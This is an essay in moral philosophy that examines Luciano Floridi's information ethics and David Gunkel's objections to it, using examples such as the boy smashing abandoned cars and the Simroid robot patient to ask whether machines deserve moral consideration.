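# David Gunkel on Luciano Floridi's Information Ethics

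## What Floridi's information ethics says

David Gunkel is an American philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University. Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who did much to establish the philosophy of information as a field and built an ethical theory on it, called information ethics (IE). In *The Machine Question* (2012), Gunkel asks whether machines can have moral responsibilities or a claim to moral consideration. Floridi's theory bears on that question because he grants some minimal moral worth to everything that exists, including machines. Gunkel thinks no ethics of its kind is more inclusive, but he rejects it because of how it extends moral consideration.

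A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and therefore owe consideration, and this standing is called moral patiency. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Floridi counts more beings as agents than this definition allows. In his 2008 chapter *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he treats a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it is a source of good, even though nobody could sensibly hold it responsible. The difference matters little for the core of information ethics, which is a theory about patients.

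### Starting from the receiver

Every action relates an agent to a patient, the one acted on. Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, sorts ethical theories by which part of that relation they consider first. Virtue ethicists begin with the agent and ask, for example, how acting bravely shapes a person's character. Consequentialists, contractualists and deontologists begin with the act, and judge it by its results, by the terms self-interested people would agree to, or by duty and universal principle. Floridi calls all four theories "standard", and in each of them the patient is secondary. He allows John Rawls as a partial exception, since people who must choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it have to think of themselves as possible patients.

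A non-standard ethics starts from the receiver of an action, whose nature and well-being determine how the agent should treat it. Floridi's examples are medical ethics, bioethics and environmental ethics. Animal ethics is not on his list but also qualifies, at least when it starts from an animal's capacity to suffer. Floridi calls non-standard theories philosophies of the victim, in contrast to standard theories, which he calls philosophies of the wrongdoer.

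Information ethics is non-standard in this sense, and Floridi also wants it to be a macroethics, a general theory that covers all moral situations, rather than a microethics, which covers one profession or field. He came to the subject through computer ethics, and complained that philosophers treated it like "carpentry ethics", a practical matter for other departments. People already used the phrase "information ethics" for practical topics such as access to data, plagiarism, privacy and hacking. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), Floridi argues that if information matters only as a means to human ends, computer ethics will probably remain an applied branch of some other theory. A macroethics has to explain what makes actions right or wrong, and for that Floridi needs to show that informational things can have worth of their own.

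### Everything as information

Floridi's main tool is the level of abstraction: the set of features under which someone describes a thing for a given purpose. His 2008 chapter introduces it with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that something has an anti-theft device and has had a single owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not original. Carole, an economist, says that the spare parts are expensive. They might be discussing a car, a motorcycle or a plane. Each picks out different features, and none is mistaken. A description that uses fewer features is at a higher level of abstraction and fits more things.

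In the 2002 article, Floridi describes a person, Mary, first as a unique individual, then as a woman, a human being, an animal, a form of life and a physical body, dropping features at each step. At the most abstract level, she is an informational entity: a package of data (her state and attributes) together with the operations that determine how she responds to what happens to her. He borrows this model from object-oriented programming, which bundles data and the procedures that act on them into "objects". A chess pawn is a simpler example. Its colour, its position and a few rules about how it moves and captures make it a pawn, so a cork can replace a lost wooden piece. Floridi does not conclude that Mary is *only* an informational entity.

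At this level, anything logically possible counts as an informational entity, including paintings, books, stars, stones, our dead ancestors and future generations. Only self-contradictory things, such as a round square, do not. Floridi's term "infosphere" refers to the whole environment of these entities, their processes and their relations, which is much larger than cyberspace. "Information" here means the pattern that a thing is, not messages or news about it.

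### From being to worth

Describing something does not show that it has value, so Floridi needs a further argument. His 2002 article starts from Kant's view that only free and rational beings have dignity. Suppose that Mary is born irreversibly brain-dead. A strict Kantian could say that we owe her nothing, in which case anyone may take her organs. Or the Kantian could say that she is still free in principle. If that means only that her being free involves no contradiction, the same is true of a chicken. If it means that she has the potential for freedom, it is false, because her condition is irreversible. Finally, the Kantian could say that she would have been free had things gone normally. Floridi agrees, but replies that this supports respect only for the Mary who might have been and gives the actual Mary no claim to it.

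In his own answer, Floridi separates two sorts of attribute. Mary has freedom as a person, but she inherits being alive and able to feel from the wider class of living organisms. If she loses her freedom, the inherited attributes can still ground respect, though perhaps of a lesser degree. Even if she loses her life as well, we still do not think it acceptable to treat her corpse however we like. Floridi cites the *Iliad*, where Apollo protests that Achilles outrages "senseless clay" by dragging Hector's body behind his chariot. The most general attribute a corpse shares with everything else that might deserve respect is being an informational entity, so Floridi makes that the minimal condition for having any moral worth.

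Much of the force of Floridi's argument comes from asking why life should be the threshold for moral consideration once we have given up rationality. Someone who draws the line at living things has chosen a level of abstraction that includes life but leaves out stones, and Floridi thinks that choice is arbitrary unless they can defend it.

The most explicit version of the argument reworks one by the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. Taylor held that something has intrinsic value if it has a good of its own, so that we can benefit or harm it, and if its flourishing is a good thing. He meant this to bring in plants and animals. It also shuts out God, should God exist, and the giant Buddha statues of Bamiyan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001. Floridi widens the terms. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, argues as follows:

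1. A thing deserves moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value.
2. It has intrinsic value if and only if we can enhance or damage it, and its existence as the thing it is is good.
3. All things, understood as informational entities, meet both conditions.
4. So all things have some intrinsic value and deserve some moral respect.

Floridi's information ethics depends almost entirely on the claim that existing is good. He treats this claim as a first principle, much as other theories treat happiness, duty or life, and defends it by pointing to how much it explains and how widely it applies. He also traces it through a philosophical tradition from Plato to Spinoza. On the resulting view, called ontocentrism, a thing qualifies for moral concern by existing, whether or not it is human, sentient or alive.

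In 1999 Floridi gave every entity an "initial, overridable, equal right to exist and develop" in a way appropriate to its nature. He added the word "minimal" in the 2008 chapter and dropped "equal" in the 2013 book, though he kept the principle's name, "ontological equality". Even in 1999 he did not think all things have the same dignity. He ranked responsible agents highest because only they can understand the infosphere and deliberately take care of it.

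### Entropy and the four principles

If being is good, the basic evil is its loss, which Floridi calls entropy. He means any destruction or corruption of an informational entity. Destruction ends the entity altogether, while corruption removes some of its properties and leaves a poorer entity in its place. His use of the word differs from its use in physics and in the mathematical theory of communication. In the 2013 book, Floridi concedes that the choice was "very unfortunate" and suggests "metaphysical entropy" for clarity.

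Floridi follows an old tradition in which evil is only a lack of good. No entity is evil just by existing, but actions and processes can be evil insofar as they damage what they affect. A world in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil.

Four principles follow. Put as instructions to an agent, and with Floridi's own numbering, they are:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere (the "null law").
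1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching them.

In 1999 the last principle mentioned only extending, improving and enriching the infosphere, but since 2008 it has also mentioned individual entities.

The lower the number of the principle an agent breaks, the more blame the agent deserves, so wrecking something is worse than failing to save it, and failing to save it is worse than failing to improve it. To earn praise, an agent must keep the null law and satisfy at least one of the others. Very few actions strictly meet that standard. Most actions we call good cause some entropy but leave the infosphere better off on balance, and Floridi accepts these as good in that qualified sense. For him any real improvement counts, whereas a strict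 consequentialist would require the best available action. He also doesn't treat every tiny loss as morally significant, since most everyday actions hardly shift the balance.

Floridi sides with the deontologists on serious wrongs. He holds that no amount of later happiness can make it right to torture a child. More generally, he says that an increase in entropy may be unavoidable but is "never morally justified".

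### How little respect, and when it gives way

In his 2013 book, Floridi asks only that we give a stone or a data file a disinterested, appreciative and careful attention to what it is, and even this demand can be overridden. The respect due then increases by degrees up to human dignity, where it is absolute. He writes that it would be "just too silly" to say that smashing a stone or erasing a file is a moral crime in itself. He points out that environmental ethicists accept culling, and that none of them thinks we have a duty to put wild carnivores on a vegetarian diet. In his 2008 chapter, he summarises the demand as "Respect and take care of all entities for their own sake, if you can".

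Any weightier value overrides the minimal claim if it appears at a lower level of abstraction, where we describe things as persons, animals or living organisms and not merely as information. If a surgeon has to cut up a sheet to make a bandage, the patient's life overrides the sheet's claim, which is real but holds only other things being equal. The natural reading of the remark that entropy is never justified is then that an overriding reason can make the action the right one to take, but the loss is still a loss.

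So the minimal claim decides a case only when no weightier consideration applies. Floridi isolates the claim with a thought experiment about a copy of our world. The two worlds are identical except that in ours someone has destroyed a stone and a data file. He holds that the copy is better, perhaps only very slightly, because more exists in it.

### The boy in the dumping ground

Floridi uses the same illustration in the 1999 paper and, nearly unchanged, in the 2013 book. A boy plays in a dumping ground full of abandoned cars. Nobody else ever comes there, and nobody uses anything in it or ever will. He greatly enjoys throwing stones at the windscreens and lights. Floridi thinks most of us would still disapprove, if only mildly, and call it vandalism, and the puzzle is to explain why.

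Consequentialists struggle to say what is wrong with the boy's game of smashing windscreens, since his fun adds to the happiness in the world and takes none away. They can say that he might do something better with his afternoon, but that does not make the game bad. Kant's rule against using people merely as means does not apply, because no other person is involved, and the boy is happy to universalise his conduct by letting anyone join in. Virtue ethicists get closest when they suggest that the game will coarsen his character. Floridi replies that this begs the question, because we expect the game to be bad for him only because we already think there is something wrong with it.

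Floridi's own explanation is that the boy shows no respect for the objects as what they are, and increases entropy "pointlessly". The word "pointlessly" matters because someone who broke up the same cars for spare parts would presumably have a benefit to weigh against the loss, while the boy has only his amusement.

The case also undermines two other explanations. On a theory based on suffering, there is no victim, because windscreens feel nothing. Floridi does not test a theory based on ownership, but it would do no better here, because the cars are abandoned and have no owner to complain. Defenders of these theories can deny that the boy does anything wrong, but they cannot easily share the disapproval and explain it by what happens to the cars.

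Floridi makes the same points separately in two other cases in the 1999 paper. In the first, he imagines cows engineered to have no sensations, so that we can carve meat from their living bodies as we need it. The cows feel no pain, but he expects most people to find the practice repugnant because it violates the integrity of the animal's body. In the second, a husband reads his wife's diary without permission and finds only memories of their love. Floridi thinks the husband's wrong is a failure to respect his wife herself, not the misuse of something that belongs to her, because a person's private information is part of who she is.

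## Why Gunkel takes information ethics seriously

Information ethics appeals to Gunkel in large part because it lets Floridi say that the boy in the dumping ground does something wrong without first showing that a car has a mind. Gunkel comes to the theory after giving up on two other ways of answering the machine question, both of which require knowing what, if anything, goes on inside the machine. *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (Gunkel 2013), which abridges *The Machine Question*, gives the shortest version of this argument. It moves from moral agency to animal ethics, environmental ethics and information ethics, then turns to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas for an alternative.

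### Can it think?

Gunkel starts with agents because most Western moral philosophers did, a history he takes from Floridi's 1999 paper. On that approach, asking who counts morally means asking who can be a moral agent. For a long time the answer was "man", and women, slaves and people of colour were included only slowly and against resistance. Machines remained excluded because they were considered tools that people make and use for their own ends.

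Philosophers who no longer wanted to rely on species membership turned to the concept of a person, which can include non-humans. Corporations, for example, are already persons in law. These philosophers disagree about what makes something a person, but nearly all their lists of criteria include consciousness, so the debate about whether machines can be moral agents became largely a debate about whether they can be conscious.

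Gunkel sees two difficulties with using consciousness as the test of moral agency. First, researchers have no agreed definition of consciousness, and some suspect that the word covers several different things. Second, even with a definition, nobody could check whether someone else is conscious, because each of us has direct access only to our own experience and has to infer everyone else's from what they say and do. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. A robot might behave just as a conscious being does while feeling and thinking nothing. Gunkel concludes that if we apply the test strictly, we cannot be certain that even human beings are moral agents.

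Strictly, nobody can prove that another person is conscious, but the evidence is very good, because other people have brains like ours and the same evolutionary history. A machine may behave as we do but have neither. So the other-minds problem is more serious for machines than for people, although Gunkel's wording sometimes suggests that it is the same for both. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that the test works tolerably well for beings like us and is least reliable for machines, which is still enough for his purpose.

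### Can it suffer?

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, proposed that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason. Peter Singer built the modern case for animals on the same idea, and held that a being's suffering counts equally with the like suffering of any other. Gunkel calls this change of question something like a Copernican revolution in ethics, since it moves attention from what an agent can do to what a patient can undergo.

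Gunkel also finds it odd that machines gained nothing from animal ethics. Descartes had put animals and machines in the same class. He thought animals were automata, and that nobody could tell a real monkey from a machine with a monkey's organs and outward shape. Animal ethicists later extended moral consideration to animals, or at least some of them, but excluded machines on the ground that they feel neither pleasure nor pain.

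But pain is a state of consciousness, so the problem of other minds comes back. Singer admits that we cannot directly experience the pain of a best friend or a stray dog. Gunkel adds an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined trying to write a program that feels pain. Dennett concluded that it cannot be done because, although we can list the causes and effects of pain, we have no coherent account of pain itself for a programmer to implement. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen raised a moral problem as well in *Moral Machines* (2009). One way to show that a machine can suffer would be to build one that does, but anyone who takes suffering seriously has a reason not to build it.

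### A robot that cries out

Descartes mentioned in passing a machine that cries out that you are hurting it. Gunkel asks whether, if someone really built one, we wouldn't have to conclude that it could feel pain. Engineers have already made machines that act hurt, and his example is Simroid, a robot patient from the Japanese company Kokoro that cries out when a trainee dentist "hurts" it.

Simroid's cry is weak evidence of pain. Its makers built it in, presumably so that students learn what would hurt a human patient, and it would come whether or not the robot felt anything. A dog's yelp is better evidence, because nobody designed it and because dogs have nervous systems much like ours. Still, a suffering test depends on inferring pain from such signs. Under that test, a careless student wrongs Simroid only if it feels pain. Otherwise the student owes the robot nothing, and only the student's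 future patients are at risk. The test gives no further help to someone who cannot tell whether Simroid feels pain.

On Floridi's theory, Simroid has a minimal claim to respect because it exists, whether or not it feels anything. Its cry also matters much less. A student who presses too hard and sets off the cry, but leaves the robot intact, causes almost no entropy in Floridi's sense, while one who snaps a cable without triggering the cry does real damage. Ordinary wear is easy to justify, since the robot helps dentists learn to spare people pain. A student who smashed it for fun would be blameworthy, like the boy who smashed the windscreens.

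The drawback is that, under information ethics, the dentist's chair has the same kind of moral claim as the robot sitting in it. Anyone who suspects that a machine that cries out deserves more than the chair does will have to find the reason at another level of abstraction.

### The last barrier

Environmental ethicists objected to making sentience the criterion for moral consideration because it leaves out plants, many animals and the rest of the natural world. Some proposed life as the criterion instead. Aldo Leopold, the American conservationist who devised the "land ethic", went further and included soils and waters.

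Gunkel takes the next complaint from Floridi, who writes in *The Ethics of Information* that even land ethics is "biased against technology and artefacts" and that its supporters consider only what is intuitively alive. The second claim is unfair to Leopold, whose land ethic includes soils and waters, which are not alive in any ordinary sense. But their inclusion strengthens the charge of bias. If a river can belong to the moral community, a robot cannot be excluded for being inanimate, and the remaining difference is that somebody made the robot.

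Floridi removes this barrier too. He says that information ethics "brings to ultimate completion" the process of enlarging the class of moral patients, and Gunkel accepts the description. The theory matters so much to Gunkel's argument because it includes everything that exists. If philosophers could ever do justice to machines by enlarging that class, Floridi should have done so.

Kenneth Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, objects to Floridi's use of this history. Philosophers have extended moral standing to animals, plants and land, but he argues that this alone gives us no reason to extend it again, and that many people reject even the first extension. Himma is right that the history is poor evidence for information ethics. But Gunkel uses it to argue that each theory extended moral standing by a criterion that excluded others, which can be true even if Floridi is wrong to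 extend it to stones.

### Agents that nobody can wrong

Gunkel borrows one more argument from Floridi to link agents with patients. In *The Machine Question* he complains that most writers on machine ethics ask how to make machines behave well and ignore whether we owe machines anything. He accuses Wallach and Allen of a "bait and switch" for raising the second question and then retreating from it. He argues that an agent that is never a patient is "unrealistic", a point Floridi and his co-author Jeff Sanders made in 2004 when they likened such an agent to a supernatural being that affects the world but can't be affected by it.

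Colin Allen replied in a review of Gunkel's book that a good surgeon need never have had an operation, and a good literary agent may be unable to write a good book. So Gunkel needs a specific argument that nobody can be a moral agent without also being a moral patient. Allen adds that present machines cannot suffer but can still behave in ethically significant ways, and that engineers have to control that behaviour whether or not we call it moral agency.

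Allen's examples are weak. The surgeon could need an operation tomorrow and is a moral patient in any case, so Allen has not described an agent whom nobody can wrong. But the comparison with a supernatural being does not rule out such an agent either. We can affect anything in the world, including a delivery robot, but the dispute is about whether we wrong the robot by denting it. Floridi can infer that we do because he thinks anything we can damage has at least a minimal moral claim. Gunkel later rejects information ethics, so he cannot rely on that step, and Allen is right to ask him for another argument.

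### The complaint that Floridi admits too much

Himma thinks Floridi's theory leads to absurd results. If everything deserves respect as information, then so do nuclear weapons, heaps of garbage, and things that never existed, such as the son a childless woman might have had. Himma would sooner give up the belief that we owe respect to a corpse than accept this. He argues that the case of the brain-dead Mary at most forces us to accept both claims or reject both. Her being an informational entity also doesn't explain why we treat her corpse with more respect than a rock, since a rock is one too. Floridi can appeal to other attributes, but so can a philosopher who rejects information ethics.

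In the 2013 book, Floridi answers an unnamed sceptic who finds the theory counterintuitive. He says that what people normally value is a matter for sociology, and that people who once saw no value in slaves or foreigners were wrong. He also points to Buddhist and Shinto traditions that find value in things without feelings. Finally, he argues that we need a reason to start hating something but not to start loving it, so we need not worry about respecting the universe too much. The historical examples show that being counterintuitive counts little against a theory. The remark about love is less convincing, because the respect Floridi asks for comes with duties, and people can reasonably ask for a justification before they accept new ones.

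Himma also has a more technical objection. He reads Floridi as defining an information object as a set of propositions that describe a thing. Nobody can destroy a set of propositions, so nobody could break the principles against entropy. If you burn a disk, the description of the disk is unharmed. Floridi rejected this reading in 2008, when he replied to another critic who had taken information to be a description of something. By an information object he means the thing itself, understood as a structure, so burning the disk does destroy it.

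Philip Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, concedes much more. He agrees that we owe moral consideration to some nonhuman things, even inanimate ones. But he argues that we can respect a thing without thinking it has intrinsic value. We respect a flag for what it symbolises, and other people's belongings because they matter to their owners. And even if some inanimate things had intrinsic value, it would not follow that all of them do. Brey proposes that Floridi base respect on what things do for people or mean to them, which might leave many things with no claim to respect.

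Floridi replies that he never inferred value from respect. He holds that things deserve respect because they have value, and that we should presume they have it until they are "proven guilty". This corrects the logic but doesn't refute Brey's rival explanation. Floridi's examples begin with our reluctance to treat a corpse or wrecked cars as we please. If Brey can explain that reluctance by what these things mean to people, the examples give less support to the claim that things have intrinsic value. His account fits the corpse well, but the cars are harder to explain because Floridi stipulates that nobody uses them or ever will.

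Brey also argues that information ethics makes everything equal. On his view, a human being and a vat of toxic waste have the same value when considered only as informational entities, so any reason to value the human being more must come from another theory. Floridi answers that things can all have some value without having equal value, just as all physical things have a size without all being the same size. He adds that destroying some things may even be a duty.

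In *Understanding Information Ethics*, a set of replies to other critics, Floridi (2009) also ranks entities by how much they contribute to the welfare of the infosphere. A biological virus ranks so low that we must destroy it for the sake of everything else. Floridi's theory therefore does allow for unequal worth, and Brey is wrong to charge it with strict equality. But the ranking seems to conflict with Floridi's view that human dignity is absolute, since a person who contributes very little would rank low. Floridi also gives no measure of contribution, and says that such judgements take practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator". Brey's related worry, that the theory gives little guidance in hard cases, is therefore still partly justified.

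Tony Doyle, in *A Critique of Information Ethics* (2010), would keep the boundary of the moral community roughly where animal ethicists put it. He argues that Floridi has not shown why the community should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences, and he finds the theory's practical implications unclear. Floridi again replies to the first point that the burden of proof lies with those who exclude. To the second, he replies in the 2013 book that a physics textbook will not repair your car either, and he lists applications to the digital divide, computer games and online trust. Gunkel would object to Doyle that we cannot verify suffering from outside. That objection supports caution about doubtful cases, which may one day include robots, but it hardly justifies admitting stones.

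Gunkel objects that someone sets a condition for moral consideration which others then have to meet. In the 2013 article he writes that the problem "rests with the strategy itself", and he would object just as much if only human beings met the condition. He does not mind how many things Floridi includes, unlike Himma, Brey and Doyle, who all think Floridi has included things that do not belong.

### Respect and rights

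Gunkel's title refers to the rights of machines, but Floridi's minimal respect falls well short of rights in the usual sense. In a footnote, Himma explains that a being with full moral standing has rights, such as a right to life, that limit what others may do to it, while a being that is merely "morally considerable" is entitled only to have its well-being taken into account when others decide what to do. Himma thinks this weaker standing should at least rule out destroying something for no reason, which is close to what Floridi says about the boy and the cars. A robot with that standing would have no right to own property or to stay switched on.

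The terminology is not always consistent. Floridi wrote in 1999 of an overridable right to exist and develop, and Brey describes the theory as granting "minimal rights". If any claim that places a duty on someone is a right, then on Floridi's theory even a stone has a very weak right. A robot has this right only because everything does.

In a 2017 article in the *Financial Times*, Floridi called speculation about robot rights "distracting and irresponsible", given the more pressing issues at hand. This is compatible with his view that even a data file has moral worth, because someone can hold that everything deserves a little respect and also that debating special rights for robots is a poor use of attention. In the 2013 book, Floridi had already denied that information ethics is about robots like those in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. But he cannot consistently call it silly to ask whether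 we owe machines anything, because his own theory implies that we do.

Gunkel took up the subject at length in *Robot Rights* (2018), where he separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should, since someone might accept that they can and still oppose giving them any. In an article for the MIT Press Reader, *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, he quotes Floridi's remark and argues that people too easily assume that robot rights must mean human rights. He uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities to show that an entity could have one kind without the rest. For instance, two French lawyers have proposed a right to privacy for household robots such as Alexa, to protect the family's data, and granting this right would not require granting others, such as the right to vote.

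This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the idea absurd, but Floridi's charge was about priorities. Gunkel's only reply to that is that how we approach the question will shape morality and law for a long time and affect other beings as well as ourselves. The privacy example does not help him much either, because the right would exist to protect the family, and lawmakers could grant it without believing that anyone owes the device anything. Gunkel says he cannot answer whether any robot should have rights. He is more interested in an assumption he finds on both sides of the legal debate, that everything must be either a person or property.

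## Gunkel's objections to information ethics

Gunkel complains that earlier animal ethicists left out plants and environmental ethicists left out machines, but he doesn't make this complaint about Floridi. In the 2013 article he grants that information ethics covers anything that exists, has existed or could exist, and says that Floridi's way of developing it "has a good deal to commend it". If the theory still excludes anything, it is alterity, the otherness of another being, which no shared category captures. The theory includes Simroid, the robot dental patient, on the same ground as the chair it sits in, so whatever makes the robot unlike a chair plays no part in its inclusion.

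Gunkel gives three arguments for this in his main text and a fourth in a footnote. Floridi's replies discussed here all answer other people. He published his replies to commentators in 2009, before Gunkel's book came out. In the last chapter of *The Ethics of Information*, he addresses an imaginary sceptic and does not include Gunkel among the critics he names as sources.

### Turning the pair around

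Floridi gives priority to the moral patient rather than the agent, unlike most moral philosophers. Gunkel objects that this only reverses the order of agent and patient. He takes from Nietzsche, Heidegger and Derrida the idea that reversing an opposition leaves its structure intact. He therefore argues that information ethics offers a new perspective but does not "necessarily change the rules of the game".

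For support he quotes a definition from Himma's 2004 article. On this definition, a thing has moral standing exactly when two conditions hold:

1. there is a moral agent with a duty about how to treat the thing, and
2. the agent owes that duty to the thing itself.

The second condition is needed because we can owe a duty about a thing to someone else. If you borrow a neighbour's bicycle, you have a duty not to wreck it, but on most views you owe that duty to the neighbour. Floridi thinks the bicycle has a small claim of its own.

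Gunkel takes the definition to show that concern for the patient is "really nothing more than the flip-side" of the old agent-oriented, human-centred ethics. The definition does link the two, because "agent" and "patient" are correlative terms, like "debtor" and "creditor", and nobody can explain one without mentioning the other. But it leaves open who the patients are, so Kant, Singer and Floridi could all accept it and still disagree about whether anyone can wrong a dog or a windscreen. It also doesn't mention human beings, so it cannot show that patient-oriented ethics is still human-centred.

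Floridi would accept that he keeps the distinction between agent and patient, since he describes any action, reduced to its "minimal logical structure", as a relation between the two. But the comparison with masters and servants fails because agent and patient are roles, and one being can fill both. In a suicide, as Floridi points out, they are the same person. On his theory every agent is also a patient, so agents lose no standing when patients come first. He also asks agents to choose as they would if they were the patient, and to look after the well-being of both, which is closer to removing the ranking than to reversing it.

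Starting from the patient also changes some verdicts. On Floridi's account, the boy who smashes the abandoned cars does wrong, while consequentialists and Kantians, as Floridi presents them, struggle to fault him. Floridi wants people to ask "what should not be taken care of, in principle?" instead of why they should care about a thing. This is a considerable change, although the agent is still the one asking.

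Gunkel is right that information ethics keeps the distinction between agents and patients, but he hasn't shown that this is a fault. To show that, he needs a reason to think it is always a mistake to describe ethics as something agents owe to patients. He finds one in Levinas, who holds that another being makes a demand on us before either of us is an agent or a patient. The inversion argument adds little without that claim.

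### More of the same

The argument about centres is more serious. Gunkel thinks the apparently rival human-centred, animal-centred, life-centred and being-centred theories all work in the same way. Each theorist picks a feature and gives moral standing to whatever has it. This requires finding what many different individuals share and setting their differences aside. Gunkel quotes Levinas, who described most of Western philosophy as "a reduction of the other to the same" by means of a "middle or neutral term". Gunkel thinks this does considerable violence to others, however many of them a theory includes.

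Floridi's own method makes the charge plausible, because a more abstract description fits more things only by leaving features out. Describing Mary as human conveys a fair amount about her, describing her as alive conveys much less, and describing her as an informational entity conveys almost nothing. A theorist who wants to include everything therefore has to rely on a feature that can't distinguish one thing from another.

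One of Floridi's 2009 replies leaves him more open to Gunkel's objection. Answering a commentator named Vaccaro, Floridi explains that he wants to interpret all agents and patients informationally, including humans and animals, not merely add digital things to the list of beings that count. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he has only made that list a bit longer, but it also puts everyone under the same description, which is what Gunkel objects to.

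Gunkel quotes the passage that contains Floridi's best defence, but doesn't ask whether it answers him. Floridi writes that every informational entity has a dignity "constituted by its mode of existence and essence", meaning all the basic properties that make it what it is, and a claim to exist and develop in a way appropriate to its nature. So everything is included for the same reason, but what we owe it depends on what it is. For example, a technician who strips out Simroid's sensors spoils it as a simulated patient, but the chair has no sensors, so it can't be spoiled in that way.

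Floridi himself makes an objection to Kant similar to Gunkel's. He says that a Kantian who respects Mary respects "the universal type she instantiates", that of a free and rational human being, rather than Mary as an individual.

Floridi's own remedy is only partial. It separates Mary's attributes as a person from those she inherits from wider classes, but she shares her attributes as a person with every other person, and her minimal worth rests on what she shares with everything else in the infosphere. Floridi leaves the specific essence of each kind of thing to "a plurality of ontologies", and for human beings he refers to the analysis of human rights. Most of the account of what is distinctive about a being, and what we owe it as a result, therefore comes from outside information ethics.

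Floridi anticipated the charge that he replaces one centre with another. In a chapter on globalization, he admits the risk that an ontocentric ethics might be just one more "centrism" that overlooks the diversity of cultures. He answers that his informational picture of the world is deliberately minimal, so people with rich and incompatible views of human nature or religion can keep them and still share something. He calls the idea of one ultimate picture that absorbs all the others a myth, "and a violent one at that". Gunkel agrees about that danger, but Floridi is defending cultures with different views of the world, while Gunkel is concerned with what happens to any being, whether a person or a machine, when someone counts it as one more instance of a type.

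Floridi recalls a harsher version of the objection from a conference in the 1990s, where a well-known computer ethicist compared him to the Nazis, who tattooed numbers on prisoners' arms. He calls this "rhetorical nonsense" and says that describing people as animals does not diminish them either. He is right about description, since a biologist who classes Mary as a primate does not stop her friends from knowing her as Mary. The Nazis treated people as nothing more than their numbers, and Floridi does not ask anyone to do that.

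I think the centrism argument half succeeds. Gunkel is right that Floridi's reason for including a thing has nothing to do with what sets it apart. It doesn't follow that Floridi treats everything alike, or that he wrongs anything by including it. For those conclusions, Gunkel needs the stronger premise that we wrong a being whenever we describe it by properties it shares with others. On that premise, even a complete list of Mary's properties would wrong her, since each of them could belong to someone else. But then every general statement in ethics would wrong those it describes, including the statement that we should respect others in their alterity, because "other" applies to everybody.

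### Who sets the test

The environmental philosopher Thomas Birch objected to any test that a being must pass before it counts morally. He wrote in 1993 that instituting such a test is "an act of power over, and ultimately an act of violence". In a 1995 essay he added that anyone who grants rights to others must already be in a position of power. Gunkel quotes both remarks and applies them to Floridi. Even if the test is only existence, someone has chosen that test on behalf of everyone else.

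Birch's description fits the older tests well. When only human beings counted morally, those who already counted could decide who was fully human, and Gunkel notes that people kept renegotiating who qualified.

Existence differs from other tests for moral consideration because everything that exists passes it. Nobody can use Floridi's test to exclude a slave, an animal or a robot from what Birch called the "club of consideranda", the beings that deserve consideration. The remaining objection is that somebody chose the test. That is true, but a philosopher who publishes a criterion forces nobody to adopt it. Even a criterion with the force of law isn't wrong merely because it is an act of power, since the laws that abolished slavery were acts of power too. Gunkel himself allows that one could argue that some criteria have been better than others. If so, we still have to ask whether Floridi's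 is a good one, and it doesn't help to point out that somebody chose it, since that is true of every criterion.

Floridi defends the universality of his theory at length, but against a different opponent, a sceptic who finds the claim unclear or even contradictory. He separates five things that "universal" might mean:

- the theory applies to everything that ethics concerns;
- it is impartial;
- everyone involved can accept it without coercion;
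- it can take in ever wider circles of those with a stake in an action;
- it is not relativist.

Acceptance without coercion is the sense of universality closest to Birch's worry. Floridi says that if it means everyone actually agrees, then no ethics is universal, and the existence of the Ku Klux Klan would undermine the universality of human rights. If it means everyone ought to agree, he thinks it reduces to applicability and impartiality. This is a reasonable answer to the sceptic, but it allows a theory to be universal without anyone's actual agreement, and Birch and Gunkel object to deciding for others in that way.

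Floridi makes a more relevant remark later in the same chapter, where he denies that there is any single correct account of intrinsic value and calls the search for one "inevitably intolerant". If he offers his own account as one among several, he claims less power than Gunkel supposes. But this modesty is hard to reconcile with an argument that sets out what a thing must be like to deserve any respect at all.

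Gunkel could have made a stronger case by examining how information ethics ranks entities once it has granted them all some moral worth. Another of the sceptic's objections is that information ethics makes everything equal. Floridi replies, as he did to Brey, that all things can have some worth without having the same worth. He compares this with Buddhism, in which killing an animal is a minor offence and killing a human being a much more serious one. This answers the charge of strict equality, but someone still has to rank the entities. Floridi would rank them by how much they contribute to the well-being of the infosphere, and he leaves it to people's practical wisdom to judge that contribution. People who can rank a virus so low that we must destroy it might also rank an obsolete robot very low.

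Someone also has to decide what counts as one entity. Floridi concedes that his theory does not fix exactly which information makes up an individual. He compares people to waves, which a surfer can recognise although nobody can say exactly which drops belong to which wave. This vagueness can affect judgments of harm. A recycling firm that regards the robot Simroid as a stock of reusable parts will see little loss in taking it apart.

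In both cases, someone with power can give a being almost no moral weight while still accepting that it has some. But any theory that lets one claim outweigh another leaves people to judge how much each claim weighs, so this is more a reason to watch how they apply Floridi's theory than to reject it.

### The footnote on Heidegger

Gunkel anticipates the reply that existence is too general a test to raise Birch's problem. In a footnote, he answers by citing the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word "Dasein" for the kind of being that we are and defined it as the entity for whom being is an issue. On this view, a cat exists, but only a human wonders what it is to exist. Gunkel says it is "possible to conclude" that Floridi's ethics is human-centred after all, because it focuses on being, and concern with being is what defines us.

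The argument is mistaken because a criterion stated by humans can cover things that aren't human. Heidegger holds that humans are distinctive because being is an issue for them. Floridi's criterion requires only being, so a stone meets it even though nothing is an issue for the stone. Similarly, only humans weigh things in kilograms, but a stone has its mass whether or not anyone weighs it. If having a human author made an ethics human-centred, Singer's defence of animals would be human-centred too, and so would anything Gunkel proposed in place of information ethics.

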